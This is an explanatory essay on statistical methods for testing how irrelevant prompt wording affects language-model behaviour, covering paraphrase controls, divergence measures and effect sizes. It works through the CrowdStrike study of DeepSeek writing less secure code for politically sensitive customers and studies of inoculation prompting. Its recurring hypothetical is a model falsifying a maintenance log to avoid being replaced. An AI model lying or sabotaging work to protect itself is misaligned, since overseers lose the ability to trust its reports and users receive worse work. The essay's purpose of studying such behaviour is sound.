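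They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question without changing its meaning, and 14.1% of the answers flipped. Chance could easily account for the difference between this rate and the rate for the gender swap. With a larger model of 70 billion parameters, 7.4% of answers flipped after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference. The larger model did show some sensitivity to gender, but its flip rate for the gender swap was 1.4 percentage points higher than for the paraphrase, about a fifth of the full 7.4%.

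Each paraphrase had to change about as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the targeted edit it was compared with, because Yang and colleagues found that changing more tokens flips more answers. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the text would therefore make the swap look harmless, and a complete rewrite would look harmful if the paraphrase changed only one word. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues measured how many tokens each targeted edit changed and gave the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts to match that number.

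Their main test used MedPerturb, a dataset of clinical descriptions that other researchers had built to study how irrelevant changes affect medical advice. Those researchers had reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they did human experts. Yang and colleagues used the same 100 descriptions and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, such as whether the patient could manage the problem at home.

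With five ways of measuring change, this made 120 tests against matched paraphrases. So many tests would produce some significant results by chance, so Yang and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests in a group, here 12. Only five results remained significant, all from colourful language with the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped that model's answers 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

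The choice of comparison also matters in the same data. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with repeated runs of the original prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded random variation. Twelve of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the change of comparison may not account for the whole drop. Still, a study that controlled only for randomness would have reported many more effects.

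The results changed again when Yang and colleagues used a fixed sentence as the comparison, adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of each description. Colourful and uncertain language now had significant effects on the larger model too. But those style edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, whereas the fixed sentence added only a few. The gender edits, which were small, remained non-significant against both comparisons.

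A method that rejects so many effects might be unable to detect any. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender again and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after paraphrasing. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found almost no effect.

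The method can also detect small effects. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether each of 4,472 people in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, was a professor or a nurse. They measured the result in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the effect was highly significant compared with both paraphrases and a fixed sentence. If a model were undecided, a shift of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The models were rarely undecided, so the share of answers that flipped was less than one percentage point higher with the gender swap than with paraphrasing.

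### Changes too small to flip an answer

Measures based on flipped answers miss many real effects. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the most likely answer, so the answer hasn't flipped. But the probability of "no" has tripled, which a hospital sending thousands of cases through the model would notice.

Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between the two sets of answer probabilities instead. Let P be the probabilities for the original prompt and Q those for the edited one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

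KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers k. It is zero when the two sets are identical and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetrical version. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

and with logarithms to base 2 it lies between 0 and 1. The change from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02. That is small, but it is above zero, and a consistent set of small values can produce a significant result when the flip rate is zero throughout.

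For each prompt, the test subtracts the divergence after a paraphrase from the divergence after the targeted edit, then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Yang and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true size of the effect. In one typical condition, tests using the two divergences detected moderate effects almost every time, while tests using the flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% expected by chance. The gap was widest when a model gave nearly every patient the same answer. On one medical question, the smaller model said "yes" to 99 of 100 patients, which left almost no room for answers to flip.

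Behavioural studies often can't use these formulas directly, because companies such as Anthropic don't release the probabilities behind their models' answers, and a log entry is free text with no fixed list of options. Running each variant many times can serve a similar purpose. If a sentence raises the share of falsified logs from 5% to 15%, the behaviour rate shows the change even though the typical response is still honest. A study that ran each variant once, or took a majority vote over three runs, would lose most of that information.

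### When the comparison hides a real effect

A feature may have an effect even if editing it changes the answers no more than paraphrasing does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may alter the meaning. In a medical description, a small rewording can change how reliable the patient sounds or which diagnoses seem plausible. The paraphrases then change the answers for good reason, so the targeted edit is compared with a baseline that is too high.

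Large edits are also difficult to match. Of the 196 MedPerturb edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the intended size. The other paraphrases all changed too little, because the procedure preferred undershooting to overshooting. This gave the targeted edits an easier standard to exceed, which makes the non-significant results more reliable and the five significant results slightly less so, although Yang and colleagues do not expect the mismatch to explain the significant results.

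A more serious limitation is that a divergence measures how far the answers moved but not in which direction. Suppose a model recommends treatment with 50% probability for every patient. Changing the patient from a man to a woman lowers the probability to 40% in every case. Paraphrasing the prompt lowers it to 40% in half the cases and raises it to 60% in the others. The average divergence is the same for both changes, so the test can't distinguish the effect of gender from that of paraphrasing. But changing the gender lowers the average probability of treatment by ten percentage points, while paraphrasing leaves it unchanged.

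This affects how to read the paper's result on DiscrimEval, a benchmark that describes a person's age, race and gender and asks for a decision on, for example, a loan. Yang and colleagues compared 14 demographic changes with matched paraphrases on two Llama models, and none remained significant. Yet describing the person as Black instead of white had raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios, and movements in random directions are unlikely to produce an average that large. The result shows that the demographic changes did not move the answers significantly further than paraphrases did, but it does not show whether they moved them more consistently in one direction.

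For claims about direction, Yang and colleagues recommend regression, which estimates an average signed shift. They used it to measure the half-point shift in the biographies. The claim about the maintenance log also has a direction, since the threat is supposed to increase falsification, so the researcher should subtract one behaviour rate from the other and keep the sign.

### The case of DeepSeek and Tibet

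*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, is one of the best-known recent studies of irrelevant wording. It tested whether political topics affect the quality of a Chinese model's code. The study used many more prompts than most behavioural studies, and its data must already contain most of the material for a reference distribution.

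CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It kept the tasks fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike added a context, such as "for a financial institution", a geopolitical phrase, such as "based in Taiwan", or both. This made 121 configurations, including the basic version. CrowdStrike ran each task five times in each configuration, which produced 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 per model.

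A language model judge scored the security of each piece of code from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 randomly chosen responses by the same rules, and on those the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Eighty-five responses are too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for every configuration. Its accuracy might vary because code written for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet, which could influence the judge as well as the tested model.

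With no additions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company also reports that several additions, including mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, made the code significantly less secure. It argues that none of the additions should have had any effect, because they were irrelevant to the coding tasks.

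CrowdStrike's published article lists the innocuous additions, including a healthcare provider, a large retail company and the phrase "based in the USA", but gives no vulnerability rates for them. Readers therefore can't see whether those rates stayed near 19%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results. He pointed out that the report gives a figure for one very specific scenario and none for prompts that mention Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings.

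That scenario also adds two things to the basic prompt, an industrial control system and Tibet. Tom's Hardware, relaying a *Washington Post* report on CrowdStrike's research, gives a rate of 22.8% for code to run an industrial control system with no political reference. If CrowdStrike measured that figure the same way, the industrial setting accounts for nearly four of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the rest. Neither article confirms that the numbers come from the same set of runs, so the split is only a rough guide.

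CrowdStrike could answer much of this criticism from data it already has. The listed additions produce exactly 121 configurations if the researchers combined 12 general contexts with nine geopolitical phrases, counting "none" as an option in each list, and used 13 named organisations on their own. Each general context would then appear both with "based in Tibet" and with "based in the USA". The difference between the two rates in each context would give 12 estimates of the effect of naming Tibet rather than the USA, none of them confounded by the industrial setting. If nearly all 12 were positive, Uren's suspicion would be much less plausible.

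The full spread of rates would provide a second check. About 30 configurations mention no politically sensitive place or group and nothing else obviously connected to China. If their rates range from 16% to 21%, Tibet's 27.2% is well outside that range, and an ordinary change of customer does not explain it. If they range from 14% to 28%, DeepSeek-R1 is sensitive to what its system prompt says about the customer in general, and Tibet's rate is not unusual.

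Chance is another reason the spread matters. Even if none of the 120 additions had any effect, their measured rates would vary around 19%, because each is based on only 250 responses. By a rough calculation that treats the responses as independent, the highest of the 120 rates would be about 25%. The published 27.2% is about 2 points above that, compared with about 8 points above 19%.

CrowdStrike used one innocuous alternative in a follow-up experiment. It asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community and repeatedly received applications with severe flaws, including one whose administration page anyone could open. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced less severe flaws. The contrast supports CrowdStrike's account, but CrowdStrike deliberately combined many triggers in the Uyghur prompt, and a football club differs from a Uyghur community in subject, seriousness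 and the likely need for security.

### What counts as irrelevant

An insertion is irrelevant if the claim being tested implies that it will have no effect. Whether a sentence is a good alternative therefore depends on the claim. A football club seems irrelevant to politics, for example, but it is hard to say whether it is the right alternative to a Uyghur organisation without knowing which claim is being tested.

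Several properties of the phrase "based in Tibet" might affect a model: its short length, its fairly uncommon place name, its unhappy associations, and its connection to a political dispute. An alternative can share some of these properties but not others.

| Property shared with "based in Tibet" | Possible alternative | What a remaining difference would support |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "based in Ohio" | Tibet has an effect that an ordinary place does not |
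| Rarity | "based in Bhutan" | The effect is not due to an unusual place name |
| Emotional charge | "based in Chernobyl" | The effect is not due to unhappy associations in general |
| Political salience | "based in Kosovo" | The effect is not due to disputed territory in general |
| Sensitivity for the Chinese government | "based in Taiwan" | The effect is particular to Tibet |

The right row depends on who is asking. A Tibetan hospital considering DeepSeek-R1 needs only the comparison with Ohio. If the model writes less secure code for it than for an American hospital, it has a reason to choose another model, whatever the cause.

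Testing CrowdStrike's proposed explanation requires a more closely matched alternative, such as Kosovo for Tibet. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have accidentally taught it negative associations with certain words, and that these associations make its code worse. If so, Tibet should have a larger effect than Kosovo. If the two had the same effect, a response to political disputes in general would explain the result just as well.

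One published figure gives some reason to doubt CrowdStrike's explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, the rate of flawed code for an industrial control system rose to 42.1% when the request was on behalf of the Islamic State, compared with 27.2% for Tibet. Governments around the world regard the Islamic State as a terrorist organisation, so a model would not need special Chinese training to associate it with danger. DeepSeek-R1 might write worse code for any customer that its training data portrays unfavourably. CrowdStrike's explanation could still account for why Tibet is one of those customers, but testing it would require prompts that name groups with a bad reputation and no connection to Chinese politics.

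An alternative can also be too similar to the topic being tested. Taiwan shares nearly everything that CrowdStrike thinks matters about Tibet, so CrowdStrike's explanation predicts an effect for both. A researcher who treated Taiwan as an irrelevant alternative and subtracted its rate would remove the effect under study and report finding nothing.

Emotional charge deserves particular attention because there is direct evidence that it matters. Shaw and colleagues chose ten unpleasant, ten neutral and ten pleasant stories from a psychological database in which people had rated short texts from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse someone from an ordinary duty. They began each dilemma with "Later" to separate it from the story.

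Compared with no story, the unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by more than 30% on average for the most affected model, even in dilemmas with a clearly right answer. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop was a little over 10%. On another benchmark, made of personal conflicts posted on Reddit, unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B 7.1 percentage points more likely to conclude that everyone involved had behaved badly. The difference from neutral stories was 4.45 points, so more than a third of the apparent effect came from adding any story. The rest is still an effect of content that should not matter, and if the alternative is duller than the target, the result will still include it. Most of the models in this study were small, and the shifts for GPT-4.1 were often not significant.

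Even a plain statement of fact can influence a model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) compares several kinds of unneeded context before simple factual questions. Models gave a higher probability to words that appeared in the context, whatever the context was about. Statements on an unrelated topic, and even random words, slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in nearly every model, but statements on a related topic could help. For example, a sentence about the main language of Russia made it clearer that a question about "the language of" Argentina was meant literally. The paper criticises earlier work for treating all irrelevant context as one harmful category.

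The choice is just as open for the maintenance log as for Tibet. The archive sentence tests whether the threat has more effect than a dull administrative remark. "An honest entry will lead to the replacement of the pump" is much closer in wording and still gives honesty a consequence. "An honest entry will lead to the dismissal of the night engineer" also keeps the harm. If the model falsifies the log as often to protect the engineer as to protect itself, the researcher has found that it is willing to lie to prevent harm, and has no evidence of self-preservation.

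But neither of those sentences is irrelevant in the ordinary sense, because replacing a pump costs money and a colleague's job is a real consideration. They belong in the study as separate conditions that test rival explanations. Mixing them with the irrelevant insertions would widen the reference distribution and make a real effect look ordinary.

The candidate sentences, like the variants, have to be sorted before any runs. The same reviewers can rate each one for length, unpleasantness and relevance to the task. If a sentence about canteen menus then doubles the rate of falsified logs, it has to stay in, because removing it would narrow the reference distribution and make the threat's effect look more exceptional than it is.

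### Why one control is too few

Two reasonable controls can lead to opposite conclusions about the same claim. Yang and colleagues found such a case when they used Q-Pain, a set of 50 medical cases for studying racial bias in pain treatment, to test whether GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, denied treatment more often to Asian men than to white men. The result was highly significant when the control was a fixed sentence about a reviewed patient record. When the controls were paraphrases matched to the size of the edit, the estimated effect almost disappeared (p = 0.43).

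Irrelevant prompts have become a standard control in research on a training technique called inoculation prompting. When developers fine-tune a model, or train it further on a set of examples, the examples may teach an unwanted trait along with a useful one. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that requests the unwanted trait, and removes the instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* gives an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model writes in capitals but still answers in English.

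The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the model doesn't need to learn it as a general habit. If so, an unrelated instruction should have little effect. Anthropic reported early on that irrelevant changes to the training prompts did have a much smaller effect.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested more irrelevant prompts in more settings. The prompts included statements such as "Honey never spoils" and "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and invented characters such as a perfume designer. Riché and Warncke trained models on several kinds of data, including bad medical advice, insecure code and pairs of writing styles, and measured how strongly the trained traits appeared under a different prompt.

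The effects of irrelevant prompts varied widely. In an experiment with pairs of styles, such as answering in French and being playful, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, they made the traits generalise better. When the training data was bad medical advice, a prompt about a chess player reduced the model's wider misbehaviour, and Riché and Warncke could not explain why. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt had a significant effect. In a few experiments, irrelevant prompts had much of the effect of real inoculation prompts, and sometimes all of it.

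Riché and Warncke's explanation is that a model can learn to show a trait only when a particular piece of text is present. If "Honey never spoils" appears in every training example, it may become a trigger, and the trait weakens when the sentence is gone. An ordinary inoculation prompt can work partly this way too. They still think inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a later study, supports them. It reports that strong inoculation prompts reduced broad misbehaviour from about 7% of responses to 0.3% or less, and that prompts requesting the trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did.

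If a researcher had used only one irrelevant prompt in these experiments, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose. With the chess player prompt, part of the effect on medical advice would have seemed unrelated to the content of the instruction, while with another prompt the whole effect would have seemed to depend on that content. Some of this variation may be accidental, because each result came from one training run. These prompts also acted during training, so the size of their effects is weak evidence of how much adding a sentence to a test prompt would matter. Choosing a control is just as difficult for test prompts, though, because nobody could have identified the influential prompts by reading them.

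Political scientists faced this problem earlier in survey experiments, where some participants read a text about the topic and others read a placebo text about something else. Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers chose placebos inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know exactly which side effects of reading the placebo must match. To limit their own influence on the choice, they had GPT-2 generate 5,000 placebo texts, which they used in two experiments with 2,975 participants.

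Automatic generation does not make the texts neutral. In *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Crabtree and Marx measured the sentiment of more than a million texts that GPT-2 generated from 4,335 opening phrases, and they advise caution with the tool because of its biases. Newer models write better, but a family of 50 irrelevant sentences from one generator could still be more cheerful than the threat it is meant to match. The reviewers' unpleasantness ratings would show this before the study begins.

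The target also needs several wordings, because a quirk of a single wording could put its result outside the reference distribution. For the maintenance log, the researcher could write ten versions of the threat and 50 irrelevant sentences, and use the 100 templates in which only one sentence changes. The researcher would then randomly assign one version of the threat and five irrelevant sentences to each template, with every sentence appearing in ten templates, for a total of 600 prompts.

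Testing each threat and each irrelevant sentence in the same number of templates keeps the amount of noise in their results the same. If the researcher tested one threat in all 100 templates but each irrelevant sentence in only ten, the extra noise would spread out the irrelevant results and make the threat look more ordinary than it was. With equal numbers, the researcher can fairly compare the behaviour rate for each version of the threat with the rates for the 50 irrelevant sentences, either by ranking them or by expressing the difference in units of the irrelevant rates' spread.

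## Reporting the size and spread of an effect

The researcher has a behaviour rate for every variant and has to summarise these rates in a few numbers. Suppose the maintenance log study has 100 templates, each with one version that threatens replacement and one that mentions the archive, and the behaviour rate averages 18% for the threat versions and 12% for the archive versions. The threat may have added about six percentage points in every template, or it may have done nothing in 90 templates and added 60 points in the other ten. Both cases would give the same averages, so the researcher has to report the spread of the effect as well as its size.

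### The usual summaries

In the formulas below, p₁ is the behaviour rate in the target condition, p₀ is the rate for the irrelevant alternatives, and s is a standard deviation.

| Summary | Formula | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in behaviour rate | p₁ − p₀ | How many more runs in every 100 show the behaviour |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | How the effect compares with others that start from different rates |
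| Standardised difference | d = (p₁ − p₀)/s | How large the effect is beside some kind of ordinary variation |
| Share with the claimed sign | Templates in which the rate rises ÷ all templates | Whether the effect depends on a few templates |
| Quantile | The rate that a chosen share of variants stay at or below | How the model behaves in unusually bad variants |
| Worst case | The highest rate of any variant | How bad the behaviour gets within this set |

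The difference in percentage points should come first, because readers can understand it without knowing statistics. A relative increase usually sounds more impressive and needs the starting rate beside it. For instance, the relative increase of "almost 50%" that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet was a rise of 8.2 points from 19%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds are 0.22 at 18% and 0.14 at 12%, so the odds ratio is 1.6. Statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes usually produce odds ratios, but readers easily mistake them for ratios of probabilities. For example, a behaviour that rises from 50% to 75% becomes 1.5 times as common, but the odds ratio is 3.

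Odds ratios also change when researchers pool unlike variants. Suppose the threat triples the odds in every template, but half the templates start at a rate of 10% and half at 90%. Those rates rise to 25% and about 96%, so the pooled rate rises from 50% to about 61%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. A researcher who reports an odds ratio should state whether it describes a single template or the pooled rates.

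The share of templates with the claimed sign is the most direct check on whether a few prompts produced the whole result, but measuring it takes many runs per template. Suppose the threat raises the rate from 12% to 18% in every template, and the researcher runs each template ten times with the threat and ten times without it. Only about 52% of the templates will show an increase. By chance, about 24% will show a tie and another 24% a decrease. With 100 runs of each version, about 86% will show an increase.

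### What the difference is divided by

Researchers most often quote the standardised difference, usually called Cohen's d, which is also the easiest summary to misinterpret. The six-point difference gives a d of 1.2 if the behaviour rates of the log variants have a standard deviation of 5 points, but 0.3 if the standard deviation is 20 points.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the threat would have a large effect in one case and a small one in the other. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary and notes that a reliable reduction in suicides would matter even at a d of 0.1. He also describes a more intuitive measure, the probability of superiority. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen threat variant will have a higher rate than a randomly chosen archive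 variant about 80% of the time when d is 1.2, and about 58% of the time when d is 0.3.

Researchers can choose among several standard deviations, and Lakens complains that they call the result Cohen's d however they calculated it. The most common choice pools the spread within the two conditions:

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)},

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of variants and s₁ and s₀ their standard deviations. When the two spreads differ a lot, he recommends Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of the comparison condition alone. That suits a study with a reference distribution, because the irrelevant alternatives define what counts as ordinary variation, while the threat may have widened the spread in its own condition.

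Matched templates allow another choice, the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If r is the correlation between a template's two rates, it is

s_diff = √(s₁² + s₀² − 2r s₁s₀).

Suppose both conditions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and r is 0.92 because a tense template produces a high rate with either sentence. Then s_diff is 8 points, and the paired version of d, d_z, is 0.75 instead of 0.3. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure. d_z is a good guide to how consistent the effect is across templates, but it leaves out most of the variation among the situations. A reader who sees only "d = 0.75" can't tell which standard deviation the researcher divided by, so the paper should name the denominator and give its value in percentage points.

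### Averaging before dividing

The denominator also depends on how many runs the researcher averaged for each variant. Experimental psychologists have the same problem when they measure the same people repeatedly. The main example in Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, is an experiment in which 1,020 people had to recognise 420 words as quickly as possible. Briefly flashing a string of similar letters made them about 16 milliseconds faster.

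Brysbaert and Stevens got a d of 0.087 when the denominator included every source of variation. They got 0.87 when they averaged each person's times over the words before computing d, and 1.24 when they averaged each word's times over the people instead. Much of the difference came from the number of measurements in each average. With 20 words per person instead of 420, the d of 0.87 fell to 0.19.

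Averaging removes noise from the denominator but leaves the numerator alone. In a prompt study, the variance of the measured rates is roughly

s² = σ_b² + w/m.

Here σ_b² is the between-variant variance of the true behaviour rate, w is the average variance of a single run within a variant, and m is the number of runs per variant. For rates of 18% and 12%, this gives the following values of d.

| Runs per variant | d if true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points | d if it is 20 points |
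|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 1.20 | 0.30 |

With one run per variant, d is the same in both columns, because every result is a yes or no and the data can't show how much the variants differ. The researcher can estimate σ_b by subtracting the expected noise, w/m, from the observed variance, and then divide by that estimate. Adding variants makes the estimate more precise without inflating d in this way.

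Including more variation in the denominator makes an effect size smaller. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), which compares language-processing models across many languages, reports that many effect sizes fell below 2 once the calculation allowed for chance in the choice of languages.

### Smoking advice and a d above 4

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) report some unusually large values of d in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They asked six models four questions about quitting smoking and prefixed each question with one of 12 descriptions of the person asking, such as a 16-year-old student or a 40-year-old lung specialist. They tested each model with and without a system prompt that listed the facts every user should receive. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,880 responses.

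To measure the system prompt's effect, the researchers averaged the five repetitions, which left 48 pairs of averages for each model, and calculated the paired d. For answer length, the magnitude of d exceeded 4.4 in three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers became 662 words shorter (d = −4.86), Gemini 2.5 Pro's 525 words shorter (d = −4.75), and Grok 4.3's 327 words shorter (d = −4.43).

Averaging before dividing explains little of the size of these effects. The paper also gives the standard deviations of single responses, and dividing by those gives values of about 4.7, 5.1 and 4.1. The effects are large because the system prompt cut answers of fairly consistent length by about half. The choice of denominator mattered more for Claude Haiku, where the published d is 2.34 and the one based on single responses is about 1.84, and for GPT-5.5, where they are 1.16 and 0.85. Averaging isn't responsible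 for the whole gap, because pairing changes the denominator too. Readers will learn more from seeing that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers went from 1,117 words to 456 than from a d of −4.86.

In the same data, the system prompt raised the share of answers that named a prescription drug by an average of 11 points in both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, but this average hides large differences between age groups. In GPT-5.5, the share for teenagers rose from 22% to 83%, while the shares for the three older groups fell by between one and ten points. These falls may come from the question about quitting while pregnant, for which the prompt told models not to recommend the drugs. Claude Sonnet's increase also came entirely from the teenagers. The increase is not clearly an improvement, since the drugs are not approved for adolescents.

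Even larger values of d can mean that the denominator, the spread of the scores, is close to zero. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a d of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score was 0.525 in one condition and 0.866 in the other. The model failed so consistently without worked examples that its scores hardly varied. The paper warns against treating the number as a precise measurement, partly because the scores did not follow the bell curve that d assumes.

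### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

A histogram of the results for each prompt avoids many of these problems. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made such histograms in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They asked models to make choices with no right answer, between two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities, and looked for features that made an option more likely to be chosen. "Bouba" and "kiki" are made-up words that people tend to match with round and spiky shapes, and several models slightly preferred names with the softer "bouba" sounds.

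Blumer and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They repeated this until they had 50 prompts, each time showing the model its earlier versions so that it would avoid duplicates. They then formed about 200 pairs of each kind of item and presented every pair in both orders under every prompt, which made about 400 comparisons per prompt and 20,000 per model for each kind of item.

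Each feature has a winning fraction under each prompt, which is the share of comparisons won by the item that the feature favours. For the feature "larger number", for example, it is how often the larger number won. The average of this fraction over the prompts was between 70% and 79% in the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first in 82% of comparisons.

Many of the histograms were roughly bell-shaped. Chance alone gives the winning fraction over 400 independent comparisons a standard deviation of up to 2.5 percentage points, but all 21 distributions plotted for Gemini 2.5 Flash had more spread than chance would explain. A separate analysis of 14 combinations of model and item type found an effect of the prompt in 12 of them. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash's choices of numbers and names.

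The choice of prompt accounted for 1.3% to 19.5% of the variance in these combinations. Like d, these percentages depend on how much noise remains in the total variance, so they would probably rise if the researchers averaged several runs of each comparison.

Whether a claim like "the model prefers X" is fair depends on how the results are distributed across prompts. Suppose X has an average winning fraction of 60% over 50 prompts. If nearly all the prompts give fractions between 55% and 65%, the claim is fair, though the preference is mild, and a researcher using almost any one of the prompts would have reached much the same conclusion.

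If the distribution is a wide bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about a quarter of the prompts fall below 50%, so the model prefers X under most wordings and its opposite under some. The claim needs the word "usually", and a critic could easily find a prompt where the model prefers the opposite.

A distribution with two peaks is worse for the claim. If 30 prompts give about 90% and 20 give about 15%, the average is still 60%, although no single prompt gives a result near that. The model's preference for X reverses between the two groups, so the researcher should drop the general claim and find out what separates them. Blumer and colleagues don't describe a distribution like this, but they did look for prompt features that might explain the spread. They had a second language model sort the 50 prompts by grammar and vocabulary without seeing any results. Commands such as "Please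 indicate which" seemed to favour the first option more than other forms did.

Some of the spread came from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the question. The most extreme prompt asked which of the two items the model "would put first", and the model overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. That answer is sensible if the prompt is read as asking about order rather than preference, and a human reviewer might have removed the prompt. A change in meaning does not explain another outlier, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names".

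Other preferences hardly depended on the prompt. Under essentially all the prompts, invented cities named after ancient or mythical places beat the others, and those named after chess strategy or medieval trades lost. For these preferences, the share of prompts with the claimed sign is close to 100%.

A consistent winning fraction still does not show that the feature causes the preference. Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of their comparisons, depending on the model, which looks like indifference or mild dislike. But when Blumer and colleagues compared numbers that were otherwise as similar as possible, being a multiple of ten raised the chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. This is another reason to compare matched versions of a prompt.

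### Floors and ceilings

A behaviour rate can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so a difference of six points is not equally impressive everywhere. A rise from 47% to 53% has an odds ratio of 1.3, a rise from 12% to 18% has one of 1.6, and a rise from 2% to 8% has one of 4.3. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses Cohen's h for proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀.

For the same three increases, h is 0.12, 0.17 and 0.29. Calculating h requires no standard deviation, which removes the problem of the denominator, but h doesn't measure how much the variants differ.

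In the audit of smoking advice, the system prompt reduced the share of answers that sent people to a doctor or another authority from 50% to 5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 7% to zero in GPT-5.5. The drop in percentage points was much larger for Gemini, but GPT-5.5's rate could not have fallen any further.

Researchers should be careful about using a ceiling effect to explain a weak result. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that high starting rates kept mentions of prescription drugs from rising significantly in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. But GPT-5.5 started at 70%, and Claude Sonnet's rate rose significantly even though it started at 85%. Grok's average fell by ten points, which a ceiling effect could not cause.

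In the log study, some templates may be at a floor, meaning that the model never falsifies the log in either version. For these templates, the threat may have no effect, or the scenario may offer too little temptation for an effect to appear. Suppose 60 of the 100 templates are at the floor. The six-point average then comes entirely from the other 40, where the average effect is 15 points. The researcher should keep all 100 templates and report both averages, along with the number of templates at the floor.

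Rates near 0% or 100% are also unsuitable for d. *Crossing effects in the tactile temporal order judgment task*, a meta-analysis of experiments on touch, treats percentages as continuous measurements only when they are not too close to these limits. To avoid such rates, the researcher can run a pilot study with only the archive versions and keep the templates with middling rates, which leave room for change in both directions. The main study then needs fresh runs, and its result applies only to situations where the model already misbehaves some of the time.

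### Average behaviour or the worst cases

For rare and severe behaviour, the mean can be the wrong summary even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose one model falsifies the log in 60% of runs on two of the 100 variants and never on the rest, while another falsifies it in 1.2% of runs on every variant. Both have a mean of 1.2%, but the first model has a dangerous reaction to a particular kind of situation, which its developer could investigate and perhaps fix. The first model's median and 95th percentile are both zero, so reporting them would not reveal the problem either.

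A small set of variants may not include any of the dangerous kind. If 2% of the variants the generator writes are of that kind, a set of 10 independent variants has an 18% chance of including at least one. The chance is 64% for 50 variants and 87% for 100.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that ordinary rewording can move a model into this tail. They had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to trick the tested models, and estimated how likely each rewording was to get a harmful answer. Many of these probabilities were too small to measure by running the model a few hundred times, so the researchers sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it.

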